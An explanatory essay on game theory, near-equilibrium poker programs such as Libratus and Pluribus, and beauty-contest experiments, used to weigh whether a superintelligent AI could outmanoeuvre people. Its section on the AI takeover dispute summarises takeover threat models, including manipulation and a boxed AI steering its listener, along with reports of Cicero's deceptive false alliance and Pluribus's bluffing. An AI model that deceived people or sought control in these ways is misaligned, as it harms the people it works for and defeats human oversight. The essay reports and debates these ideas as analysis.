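# Superhuman game-playing AI and beauty-contest experiments as evidence on exploiting human reasoning

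## The question and the terms it needs

Game theory is the study of situations in which each person's result depends on what others choose. Two lines of research that grew out of it bear on how much a very good reasoner can gain from people who reason less well. Computer scientists have built poker programs and matched them against professionals. Economists have asked crowds to play the beauty contest, a number-guessing game in which the task is to work out what everyone else will guess.

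The results from poker and beauty contests seem to conflict. Libratus, a program for two-player poker, beat four leading professionals in 2017, and two years later its successor Pluribus beat elite professionals at a table of six. Neither program modelled the people it faced. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, and its builders, the computer scientists Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) that it did not adapt to its opponents' habits. In a beauty contest, however, a player who chooses the game-theoretic solution usually loses to someone who has made a fair guess at how deeply the other players reasoned.

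How much can a better reasoner gain by predicting people whose reasoning is limited, and what does the gain depend on? The question matters beyond games because people who worry about advanced AI and people who think the worry is overblown disagree about whether a much more intelligent machine could outmanoeuvre humans.

### Equilibrium and exploitation

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a round is an example. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the players are in equilibrium when each picks rock, paper or scissors at random with probability one third. Every move then wins, loses and ties equally often, so neither player can gain by switching.

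A best response is a strategy that earns the most against the other players' given strategies. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to play paper every round, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. At a dollar a round, that earns an average of 25 cents per round. The equilibrium strategy would earn nothing, on average, against the same opponent.

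Always playing paper is exploitative play, which means departing from equilibrium to profit from a particular opponent's mistakes. Exploitative play requires an opponent model, an estimate of what the opponent will do in each situation. It is also risky, because if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, the paper player loses a dollar a round. That dollar is the strategy's exploitability, the amount it loses, compared with equilibrium, against an opponent who plays a best response to it.

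Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018) gives this risk as the reason Libratus left exploitation out, at least "to a first approximation". Libratus did record which bet sizes the professionals favoured, but it used the record to find gaps in its own strategy, which it filled overnight with more equilibrium calculation. This approach is generally called near-equilibrium play, meaning play computed to approximate a Nash equilibrium regardless of who the opponent is.

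In poker, each player holds cards that the others cannot see, and a bet reveals some information about the bettor's hand. Each hand opens with two forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, which were 50 and 100 chips in the Pluribus matches. Researchers report win rates in milli-big-blinds per hand (mbb), the average number of thousandths of a big blind won per hand, though some papers write "per game". At those stakes, a player who wins an average of 5 chips per hand has a win rate of 50 mbb.

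Because cards are hidden, a poker strategy also needs an element of chance, as in rock-paper-scissors. Facebook AI (2019), which helped develop Pluribus, explained that a good chess move is good no matter how often it is played. But poker opponents will call a player who always bluffs, and they will fold to the big bets of a player who never bluffs, so that player's strong hands earn little. A player following an equilibrium strategy bluffs at a rate that keeps opponents from profiting by changing how they play.

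Professionals know both styles and argue about when to use each. Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It* describes a tournament player holding a pair of sixes. Folding is the best play by every calculation, but over a long day the player has noticed that this opponent bets too much on mediocre hands. The player can follow the theory and fold, or take a risk on the opponent model and stay in.

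### Guessing what a crowd will guess

The beauty contest is named after a passage in the economist John Maynard Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize went to the reader whose choice came closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. To win, a reader should predict which faces the others will pick, rather than choose the ones that she, or even most people, find prettiest, because the other competitors are also trying to guess what will win. Keynes called this the third degree of reasoning, at which one anticipates "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", and he believed that some people practised the fourth, fifth and higher degrees.

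Keynes wrote of the stock market that it is not sensible to pay 25 for an investment you believe is worth 30 if you also believe the market will value it at 20 in three months. He also thought that forecasting an asset's real yield over many years took more intelligence than getting ahead of the crowd, and that investors who tried it ran greater risks.

Economists turned the idea into a game with numbers. In a p-beauty contest, each player names a number, usually from 0 to 100. The target number is p times the average of all the numbers chosen, and the player closest to it wins. The behavioural economist Richard Thaler explains the version with p = 2/3 in Chicago Booth's *Keynes's 'Beauty Contest'* (2015). If three players name 20, 30 and 40, the average is 30, the target number is 20, and the player who named 20 wins.

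The game's only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to name 0, because only then does nobody want to change their number. If everyone named 3, the target would be 2, and each player would rather have said 2. If everyone said 2, each would rather have said 1.33, and the same reasoning applies to any number above 0. Thaler treats the game as formally identical to Keynes's competition, which is nearly right. The difference is that the newspaper competition has many equilibria, since any six faces form one if everybody picks them, while multiplying by two thirds leaves only one.

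Real crowds stop well short of it. In two contests Thaler ran through the *Financial Times*, the winning numbers were 13 and 12, though many entrants guessed 0 or 1.

Level-k reasoning is a model of where people stop. Level 0 chooses without strategy, and each level k gives the best response to level k−1. Numbers picked at random between 0 and 100 average 50, so 50 is the usual starting point. With p = 2/3 the sequence runs:

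| Level | Calculation | Number named |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | average of random choices | 50 |
| 1 | 2/3 × 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 2/3 × 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 2/3 × 22.2 | 14.8 |

In general, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches 0 as k increases but never reaches it. The target is two-thirds of the crowd's average, which is one step below that average, so a player who reasons several steps beyond the crowd guesses too low.

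Each level-k player assumes that everybody else is exactly one level below. In a variant called the cognitive hierarchy model, each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. A level-2 player who thinks the others are half level 0 and half level 1 expects an average of 41.7 and names 27.8, compared with 22.2 in the level-k model.

Models of this kind describe people's first-round choices far better than equilibrium does, as Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026) note in *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning*. They also show mathematically, and reproduce in simulations, that deeper reasoning can be a handicap. Players in their model mostly see others who reason about as deeply as they do, for instance on a leaderboard, and assume they are representative of the whole field. Everyone above the lowest levels then overestimates how deeply the others reason, and the deepest reasoners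 can lose to moderate ones. The handicap comes from these mistaken beliefs, so deep reasoners with an accurate picture of the field would not have it.

Against any given group of people, a best response earns at least as much as equilibrium play, and the difference is the most that prediction could add. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the difference is 25 cents a round. In a beauty contest with a single prize, it is normally the whole prize, because the equilibrium choice of 0 wins nothing unless nearly everyone else also chooses a number close to 0. A real player gains only part of the difference, because the opponent model will be wrong in places and may take a great deal of play to build. People can also change their behaviour once someone starts to profit from it.

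### The dispute over AI takeover

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a standard statement of the view that a machine far more intelligent than people could take control from them. Its sixth chapter describes "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful for taking control. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists these superpowers, including social manipulation and strategizing to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. An AI that was good enough at AI research could build its own social skills, so it would not need to start with every superpower.

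*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's reconstruction of the book's argument, states the resulting premise in its strongest form, that a superintelligence would have the means to bring any resources on earth, including humans, under its control. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out a more gradual version before listing objections to it. In this version, AI systems accumulate power over time because their greater intelligence makes power and resources easier for them to get than for people.

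On this side, the survey *AI Deception* (2023), by Park, Goldstein and colleagues, uses examples from games. It counts Pluribus among the AI systems that have learned to deceive, because it bluffed human players into folding. The survey also includes Cicero, a Meta program for the alliance-building game Diplomacy, which set up a false alliance so that another player would leave himself open to attack. It names loss of control over AI systems among the risks of learned deception. Unlike Cicero, which targeted a particular player, Pluribus would have bluffed at much the same rate against anyone.

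*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues from Go and the video game Dota 2 instead of poker. It observes that expert play need not look strange. An ordinary player can usually find a reason for each thing an expert did, but would still have no chance of beating one. The average rating is between 2,000 and 2,500 on a scale that runs to about 14,000.

In *The Deck Is Not Rigged*, the writer and poker professional Maria Konnikova (2020) recounts a conversation in which Sandholm told her that AI is "much better at strategic reasoning than humans can ever be". He meant this as good news, since an AI adviser could raise a naive negotiator to an expert's level. Konnikova doubts that the lesson carries over from poker, which is zero-sum, to the many human dealings in which both sides can gain. Poker's rules also define winning in advance. When Sandholm helped design a kidney exchange, somebody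 had to choose between aiming for the most transplants and the fairest distribution, and no algorithm could make that choice. Konnikova adds that the professionals who lost to Libratus got tired and had to play without the opponent-analysis software they rely on online.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing “3-dimensional chess”* (2022), make the fullest case that extra intelligence brings little strategic advantage. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and marketing, and they grant for the sake of argument that somebody will build systems with long-term goals. But they doubt the value of very deep plans. They argue that errors grow the further ahead one forecasts, until the most sophisticated model does no better than a rule of thumb and more intelligence gives no further advantage.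 They think the real world, unlike chess "or even poker", is too unpredictable for plans built on long branching sequences of moves and countermoves to help.

Barak and Edelman take their evidence on human careers from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who later ran companies with 250 or more employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and future doctors about 1.2. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, around 3 standard deviations above the mean. On social manipulation, they say only that they are sceptical, and give the example of trying to talk a dog out of a bone.

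They also change the contest, because an AI with long-term aims would face people who have AI tools of their own. They propose comparing a firm that has a human chief executive and AI engineers with a firm run entirely by AI. They present all this as more likely than not, but not proved. A reader objects in a comment under the essay that an AI would have to find only one deep strategy that works, whereas the argument has to rule out every one.

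Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give a physical reason for the same kind of limit. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. If an initial error ε grows as ε·e^(λt), where λ is the growth rate, a forecast stays within a tolerable error Δ until t = (1/λ)·ln(Δ/ε). Each tenfold improvement in measurement precision therefore extends the forecast by the same amount of time. Weather simulations, for example, become useless after about ten days.

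Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. It is not known whether the whole brain does, but Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable in principle. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes the kind of takeover story this would affect. An AI confined to a box says something that slightly alters its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, which sets off a chain of events that no human could have followed.

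Heninger and Johnson add the qualification that the statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable when its exact path does not, although in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably. This matters for games because a beauty contest requires forecasting an average, and a poker player can profit from knowing how often an opponent folds without knowing what the opponent will do on the next hand. Heninger and Johnson do not discuss beauty contests, and neither do Barak and Edelman.

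Most replies to the chaos argument accept that chaos limits prediction but deny that this would protect anyone. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* points out that it is possible to control some systems without being able to predict them. For example, a double pendulum swings chaotically, but a fast enough vibration holds it upright. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that a capable AI asked to solve a problem would make plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things.

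Heninger also used pinball to show how chaos limits skill, but a commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* pointed out that professional players score mostly in the parts of the table where they can predict the ball's motion. The result is a rather boring game with almost no limit on the score.

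## Theory: what equilibrium play guarantees and what it gives up

When two players compete for a fixed amount, the minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium player a minimum average payoff, whatever the opponent does. A poker program that plays an equilibrium strategy against one opponent will therefore not lose on average, even if it ignores how that opponent plays. However, it may earn no more than the minimum even against a poor opponent, and the guarantee does not extend to games with three or more players.

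### Why equilibrium play cannot lose on average

Suppose that in some equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, the first player earns an average of v. By definition, the second player cannot gain by switching to another strategy. Because the game is zero-sum, the first player's equilibrium strategy therefore earns at least v on average against every strategy the second could use. By the same reasoning, the second player's equilibrium strategy always holds the first to at most v on average, so v is also the most the first player can guarantee.

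Game theorists call v the value of the game. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has one. His minimax theorem states that

max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of u(σ₁, σ₂) = min over σ₂ of max over σ₁ of u(σ₁, σ₂)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two players' strategies and u is the first player's average winnings. On the left, the first player commits to a strategy and the second answers it, knowing what it is. On the right, the second player commits first. The two sides are equal, so a player with the right strategy gives nothing away by announcing it. She could publish how often she bluffs with each hand, as long as she kept her cards and her next random choice to herself.

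The value of a game need not be zero. Brown and Sandholm (2019) say that equilibrium play avoids losing on average if neither side has a built-in advantage or if the players alternate sides. In Kuhn poker, a miniature game that researchers use for testing, one side does have an advantage. The game has three cards (a King, a Queen and a Jack), a $1 stake from each player before the deal, and a single $1 bet. The second player sees what the first did before acting, which is worth 1/18 of a dollar per hand in equilibrium, and alternating seats cancels out this advantage.

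The guarantee is also only about averages. A poker player who is better than another by 10 mbb needs over a million hands to be 95 percent certain of finishing ahead, according to Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. (They count in thousandths of a "small bet", which in their form of poker equals the big blind.)

Real programs only approximate an equilibrium. Their exploitability, which is v minus the lowest average any opponent can hold them to, measures how far they fall short. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the game Libratus played, has about 10^161 decision points, so programmers solve a smaller game in which similar hands and similar bets count as the same, then translate the solution back to the full game. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, measured how much a translated strategy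 can lose in enlarged versions of Kuhn poker. With four bet sizes, the value to the first player was −0.056 per hand. A strategy computed for one bet size and translated to four could lose as much as 0.297.

Nobody can earn more than the value of the game against an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy. Blum and Dutz (2024), in *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, start from this limit and ask when a player could beat opponents with behavioural biases in nearly every round. They build on an earlier algorithm that, in a symmetric zero-sum game, brings a player's average result towards zero even if the player sees only the opponent's moves and never learns who won.

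### Mistakes that equilibrium play leaves unpunished

A poker game with a single bet shows what equilibrium play gives up for its guarantee. The pot holds 1 unit, and the bettor may bet 1 more. Half the time she has an unbeatable hand, and otherwise a worthless one. The caller has a middling hand that beats only the worthless one. If she bets, he can call by matching the bet, or fold and give up the pot.

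She should always bet the unbeatable hand, which earns her 2 units if he calls and 1 if he folds. Bluffing with the worthless hand loses 1 unit if he calls and wins 1 if he folds. Checking (declining to bet) with that hand earns nothing, because he then wins the pot. If he calls with probability c, a bluff earns 1 − 2c on average, so at c = 1/2 she gains nothing by bluffing more or less often.

Her bluffing rate has to make him indifferent in the same way. A call wins 2 units against a bluff and loses 1 against the unbeatable hand, so he breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff. She gets that ratio by bluffing with half her worthless hands. If b is the share of worthless hands she bluffs with, her average earnings are

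(1 + c)/2 + b(1 − 2c)/2

which comes to 0.75 in equilibrium. When b = 1/2, c cancels out of the formula and she earns 0.75 whatever the caller does.

| How often he calls | She bluffs with half her worthless hands | She never bluffs | She always bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| always | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

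A caller who calls 70 percent of the time calls too often, and a bettor who never bluffs collects 0.85 from him, while the equilibrium bettor still collects 0.75. But if the caller notices that the bettor never bluffs and starts folding every time, her payoff drops to 0.50. Never bluffing therefore has an exploitability of 0.25, the difference between 0.50 and the equilibrium payoff. The equilibrium bluffing rate protects the bettor from a clever caller, but it also prevents her from profiting from a careless caller's mistakes.

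Other mistakes lose money against any opponent. Ganzfried (2019), in *Mistakes in Games*, distinguishes a strategy that includes a plainly bad action from one that uses only reasonable actions but plays them with the wrong frequencies. Folding a King to a bet in Kuhn poker is plainly bad, because the King cannot lose and folding gives up the $3 already in the pot. An equilibrium opponent collects that $3 without predicting how the other player will act.

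Few actions in larger games are that plainly bad. Ganzfried shows that once Kuhn poker has more than three cards, the only actions that are inferior against every possible opponent are calling with the worst hand, folding the best hand, and checking the best hand after the other player has checked. He reaches much the same conclusion for Texas hold'em. If equilibrium play profited only from blunders like these, it would win very little from a professional.

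Equilibrium play also profits from subtler errors. Ganzfried defines a mistake as a strategy or action that no Nash equilibrium uses. One example is opening with a bet when holding the Queen in three-card Kuhn poker. A sensible opponent folds the Jack and calls with the King, so the bet wins nothing extra against the Jack and loses an extra dollar against the King. Against an equilibrium opponent, betting loses 50 cents on average, while checking loses 33.

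Strict complementarity, a standard result about linear programs, implies that a plan of play in a two-player zero-sum game loses something against at least one equilibrium strategy if and only if no equilibrium uses that plan. A player can therefore use a plan from some equilibrium far too often and still lose nothing against any equilibrium strategy. In the betting example, calling is part of the caller's equilibrium, so he loses nothing against equilibrium play by calling too often.

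Equilibrium play can leave very large errors unpunished. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) built twelve flawed players for Leduc hold'em, a two-player game with six cards and two rounds of betting. They started from an equilibrium strategy and distorted it only where it chose at random between actions, making one player raise too often, for example, and another fold too often. A best response would have won 1.26 big blinds per hand from the most extreme raiser, while the equilibrium strategy won 0.018. The equilibrium strategy's results against all twelve ranged from −0.047 to +0.041, and it scored −0.037 against a copy of itself, so the differences between its results mean little.

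### Taking a limited risk

The simplest compromise is to follow the opponent model some of the time. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) illustrates this with matching pennies, in which one player wins a dollar if two coins show the same side and loses a dollar if they differ. In equilibrium, each player chooses heads half the time. If the opponent shows heads 60 percent of the time, always choosing heads earns an average of 20 cents a round. A player who chooses heads with probability λ, and otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy, earns an average of 20λ cents. If the opponent notices and always shows tails, the player loses an average of λ dollars a round.

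Johanson and colleagues devised a better compromise for complicated games, the restricted Nash response. In their example, a player has a model of an older version of a program and expects the new version to play 75 percent of hands the same way, but it could play the rest in any way. They therefore change the game so that the opponent must follow the model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as possible. The restricted Nash response is the player's equilibrium strategy in this changed game. It is ordinary equilibrium play at p = 0 and a best response to the model at p = 1.

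In the betting example, suppose the model is a caller who calls 70 percent of the time. With p = 0.75, he calls at least 52.5 percent of the time overall, even if he folds whenever he is free to choose. Bluffs then lose money on average, so the restricted response is never to bluff. With p = 0.5, he can lower his overall rate to exactly 50 percent by calling 30 percent of the time when free, and the restricted response is still to bluff with half the worthless hands. The response changes at p = 5/7, or about 0.71, which is also how confident the bettor should be in the model before she gives up bluffing, if the alternative is a caller who knows her strategy and responds to it.

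In a game with only one decision, the response jumps from one extreme to the other as p rises, but in poker, which has many decisions, it changes more gradually. Johanson and colleagues found that a player could remove most of the exploitability by giving up a small part of the profit. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports a case in Leduc hold'em where a restricted response with p = 0.5 kept 46 percent of the best response's gain with only 6 percent of its exploitability. Mixing the best response with equilibrium play, as in matching pennies, could produce the same gain with up to 46 percent of the best response's exploitability.

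Johanson and colleagues also proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the restricted response does. Suppose one did. In the changed game, it would earn more than the restricted response whenever the opponent had to follow the model. It would do no worse when the opponent was free, because a free opponent already holds the restricted response to its worst result, and the new strategy's worst result is at least as good. It would therefore earn more overall, which is impossible because the restricted response is an equilibrium strategy in the changed game and so a best response to this opponent.

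An earlier proposal was to search directly for the most profitable strategy within a chosen limit on exploitability. Johanson and colleagues call this search infeasible even for games of moderate size, and say that researchers had used it only in rock-paper-scissors. Their method needs only a program that can find equilibria, and each poker response took less than a day to compute.

All of this limits the loss per hand but doesn't remove it, so a restricted response to the wrong model can lose a little on every hand of the match.

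### Risking only what the opponent has given away

In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (2011), Ganzfried and Sandholm observed that a player can often earn much more by deviating from equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini report that the pair also conjectured that no method could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. Ganzfried and Sandholm disproved this in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015).

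Their solution is to keep a running balance of the opponent's gifts, which are errors that cost him money against equilibrium play. The balance starts at zero. After each round the player adds her expected result against the move the opponent made, minus the value of the game. She may then use any strategy whose exploitability is no greater than the balance. Even against a perfect reply, she loses at most what the opponent has already given her, so her expected result over the whole match is never below the value of the game.

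Suppose the rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock half the time also has a fourth move, forfeit, which gives the other player a dollar. As long as he never forfeits, the balance stays at zero, because random play earns nothing on average against the other three moves. The player can see that he favours rock, but under the rule she cannot act on it.

Then he forfeits once and the balance rises to a dollar. That equals the exploitability of always playing paper, so she may now switch to it. The balance goes up by a dollar each time he plays rock and down by a dollar each time he plays scissors. If it reaches zero, she has to go back to random play and wait for another forfeit. Since he plays rock twice as often as scissors, the chance that the balance ever reaches zero is one half. Otherwise, she can keep playing paper forever after a single forfeit.

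This rule is called "Risk What You've Won in Expectation". A more cautious version plays an equilibrium strategy until the balance covers the full exploitability of a best response. Another waits until the end of the match to exploit the opponent. None of these rules could exploit the caller in the betting example. Calling 70 percent of the time loses him nothing against the equilibrium bettor, so it is not a gift, and the rules would never allow her to stop bluffing, however long he kept doing it.

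The 2015 methods need an exact equilibrium strategy to start from, which nobody has for a game as large as no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini's extension replaces the value of the game with the worst result the player's own starting strategy could produce. The player measures gifts against this lower baseline and never does worse than it in expectation.

The floor may be low, but a lower floor also leaves more room to exploit an opponent. Jeary and Turrini tested the extended method in a six-card version of Kuhn poker against an opponent who played at random. It raised the winnings of an almost exact equilibrium strategy from 0.14 to 0.27 per hand, and those of a cruder strategy, worked out for three cards, from 0.04 to 0.48. The cruder strategy probably gained more because the balance grows faster when the floor is lower. But it did worse than the almost exact strategy against an opponent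 who played at random for 100 hands and then switched to a best response.

Their algorithms also assume that both players' cards become visible after every hand. In ordinary poker a folded hand stays face down, so the opponent can't see when a player makes a gift by folding an unbeatable hand. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) studies exploitation under this restriction, using a fixed safety budget instead of a growing balance. Every strategy the player uses, including those meant only to learn about the opponent, must have a worst-case result no more than that budget below the starting strategy's.

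Li and Huang also use a budget, and they enforce it by checking each new strategy before playing it. Their program builds a cautious model from the opponent's observed frequencies, computes a restricted response, and calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win from that response. If the amount is over budget, the program discards the strategy. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's profit but cannot make it exceed the budget. The check requires searching the whole game, which is feasible in Leduc hold'em but not in full no-limit poker. Ge et al. (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, use real-time search and require only that exploiting an opponent not make a strategy more exploitable than it would otherwise have been.

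A budget per hand guarantees less than a balance of gifts, because an opponent who works out the strategy can win the full budget on every hand. But it lets the player profit from errors that are not gifts. With a budget of 0.05 in the betting example, the bettor can cut her bluffs from 50 to 40 percent of her worthless hands. She then earns 0.77 against the caller who calls too often, and at least 0.70 against any caller. Her gain over equilibrium play against the caller who calls too often is 0.02, compared with 0.10 for a perfect prediction.

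### Why the guarantee stops at two players

The proof of the guarantee relied on one player losing only if the other gains. With three players, one can change strategy and gain nothing, yet still shift money from one opponent to the other. Two players can also change strategy at once, which the definition of equilibrium does not cover.

Suppose three people each choose heads or tails. If one of them differs from the other two, that person pays each of them a dollar. It is an equilibrium for all three to choose at random, since against two random players heads and tails both earn zero on average. Now suppose two of them always choose heads, perhaps not by agreement but because they both like heads. A third player who still chooses at random matches them half the time and pays $2 the other half, so her equilibrium strategy loses an average of a dollar a round. If she had guessed what they would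 do, she could have chosen heads and lost nothing.

This game has several equilibria, including everybody choosing heads and everybody choosing tails. Brown and Sandholm make the same point with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player works out an equilibrium alone and picks a spot from it, the players will probably not end up evenly spaced. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other.

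Equilibria are also much harder to compute with more players. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that the method that produced Pluribus is not guaranteed to find one with six players, and they question whether playing an equilibrium would be wise even if they had it. They aimed instead to consistently beat elite professionals, which no theorem guaranteed Pluribus would do.

### The beauty contest with two players, three players and a crowd

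A beauty contest with a fixed prize is also a zero-sum game if each player pays an equal share of the prize to enter. The minimax theorem therefore applies when there are two players, and the equilibrium choice of 0 cannot lose. If p = 2/3 and the players name a and b, the target is (a + b)/3. This is below the midpoint of the two numbers, (a + b)/2, so the lower number is always closer to the target. Naming 0 beats any other number and ties with another 0.

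A player in a two-player contest therefore doesn't need to predict the other's choice. Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?*, point out that a player can choose 0 without believing anything about the other person's rationality, although most of their participants did not choose it at first. They note that with more players, logic alone rules out only numbers above 66.7, since the target can never be higher. Whether to go lower depends on what a player believes about the others.

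The exact best response follows from the rules. Let S be the sum of the other players' numbers and x the player's own. She hits the target exactly when x = p(S + x)/n, and solving for x gives

x = pS/(n − p)

With three players and both opponents at 50, S is 100 and the best response is 28.6. But 0 also wins, because it lowers the target to 22.2, which is 22.2 away from 0 and 27.8 away from 50. Any number below 50 wins, because when two players choose the same number, a third who chooses a lower one is always closest to the target.

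The next table keeps every opponent at 50 and changes only the size of the group.

| Players | Exact best response | Target if she names 0 | Result of naming 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0 | 16.7 | wins |
| 3 | 28.6 | 22.2 | wins |
| 4 | 30.0 | 25.0 | ties with everyone |
| 5 | 30.8 | 26.7 | loses |
| 10 | 32.1 | 30.0 | loses |
| 100 | 33.2 | 33.0 | loses |

In a small group, a player who names 0 pulls the target down. Each additional player weakens this pull, and with five players it is no longer enough for 0 to win. As the group grows, the best response approaches 33.3, the level-1 choice in level-k reasoning, which ignores the effect of a player's own number on the target.

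With only three players, 0 can lose if the other two name different numbers. If they name 10 and 100, the target is 24.4, and the player who named 10 wins.

A crowd normally contains this kind of disagreement. Suppose a player faces 99 others, of whom a third name 50, a third name 33 and a third name 22, roughly the first three levels of level-k reasoning. If she names 0, the target is 23.1 and the people who named 22 share the prize. Her exact best response is 23.3, but any number above 22 and up to about 24.5 wins her the whole prize. To land in that range using this formula, she has to estimate the others' average, which is 35, to within about two points.

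## Matches against professionals: Libratus, DeepStack and Pluribus

Between 2016 and 2019, three poker programs that made no attempt to predict their opponents beat human professionals. Their results suggest roughly how much near-equilibrium play earns against strong players. An earlier program, Claudico, had shown that a poor approximation to equilibrium is not enough. Built by Sandholm's group at Carnegie Mellon University, it lost to four professionals in 2015 by 91 mbb over 80,000 hands, according to Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) in *DeepStack*. Professionals consider 50 mbb a sizeable margin. Spice reports in *Upping the Ante* that the players noticed some of Claudico's bluffs were too obvious and exploited them.

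### How Libratus worked

Libratus played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards are dealt face up, first three, then one, then one more. The players bet before any shared cards appear and again after each deal of shared cards, which makes four rounds of betting. "No-limit" means a player can bet any amount up to all their chips. Both sides started every hand with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds.

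The first part of the program computed a blueprint, a complete strategy for a simplified game in which similar hands and similar bets counted as the same. Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus* that the simplified game had 10^12 decision points. It kept all different hands separate in the first two betting rounds, but in the last round it sorted 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million groups.

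Libratus found its blueprint by playing against itself, at first at random. After each simulated hand, the algorithm reviewed one player's decisions and calculated what the alternatives would have earned. Suppose the player was equally likely to fold, call or raise, and that folding would have earned 0, calling 3 and raising −3. The average is 0, so the algorithm adds each action's difference from the average (0, 3 and −3) to a running total for that action, called its regret. The player chooses actions with higher regrets more often, so next time it will favour calling. The opposing copy learns in the same way, and if it learns to exploit the frequent calling, the regret for calling falls again. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the strategies used during this process approaches an equilibrium.

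The second part worked during play. From the third betting round onwards, Libratus stopped following the blueprint and solved the rest of the hand in more detail, without grouping cards. It could not solve the rest of the hand as a separate game, because the right way to play one situation depends on what would have happened in others. The calculation therefore let the opponent choose, for each set of cards she might hold, between playing on and taking a payoff equal to the blueprint's estimate of what those cards were worth. The resulting strategy leaves her roughly no better off than she was against the blueprint, whatever cards she has.

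If the opponent then bet an amount not included in the calculation, Libratus solved the rest of the hand again with that exact amount added. Earlier programs had rounded such bets to the nearest size in their own calculations. Brown and Sandholm compared the two methods in a small poker game and found that exploitability was 1,465 mbb with rounding and 119 mbb with repeated solving.

Libratus also partly adjusted for mistakes opponents made within a hand. If an opponent holding certain cards could have reached the current situation only by making an earlier error, the program could let those cards earn slightly more and concentrate on the cards she was more likely to have. In *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), Sandholm gives the example of a player who has lost $372 by mistake. Libratus can then risk up to $372 and still be ahead. This resembles the balance of gifts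 in Ganzfried and Sandholm's safe exploitation, but it doesn't require predicting what the player will do next.

The third part, the self-improver, addressed a weakness in the early rounds, where Libratus still followed the blueprint and rounded unfamiliar bets. Each night it chose three opening-round bet sizes, based on how often the four professionals had collectively used them and how far they were from the nearest size in the blueprint. It computed an equilibrium response to each on a supercomputer and added the responses that were ready by morning.

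The repairs did not depend on any estimate of how often a particular person bluffed or folded, and Brown and Sandholm point out that the repairs work against all opponents. They mention one partial exception. The overnight calculation normally included a standard bet size alongside the new one, because the opponent might not always choose the new one. A second version, which they call "more risky and even exploitative", left out the standard size. Libratus used that version only against an opponent who bet the new size most of the time.

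Most of the measured improvement came from solving during play. Against Baby Tartanian8, the previous leading program, the blueprint alone lost by 8 mbb (margin of error 15), while Libratus with the full solving method won by 63 mbb (margin of error 28). Brown and Sandholm do not give a comparable figure for the self-improver.

### Twenty days against four specialists

The match took place at a Pittsburgh casino in January 2017. The four opponents, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, specialised in the two-player game, and Brown and Sandholm place them all in its top ten. Phil Galfond, a professional with over $2.3 million in live tournament winnings, told Spice that any of the four would beat him decisively. The four players shared $200,000. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the remaining $120,000 was divided according to how much better each player did than the worst of the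 four.

To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers put the professionals in pairs and mirrored the cards, so that one player in each pair received the cards Libratus held against the other. One player in each pair sat in the public poker room and the other in isolation.

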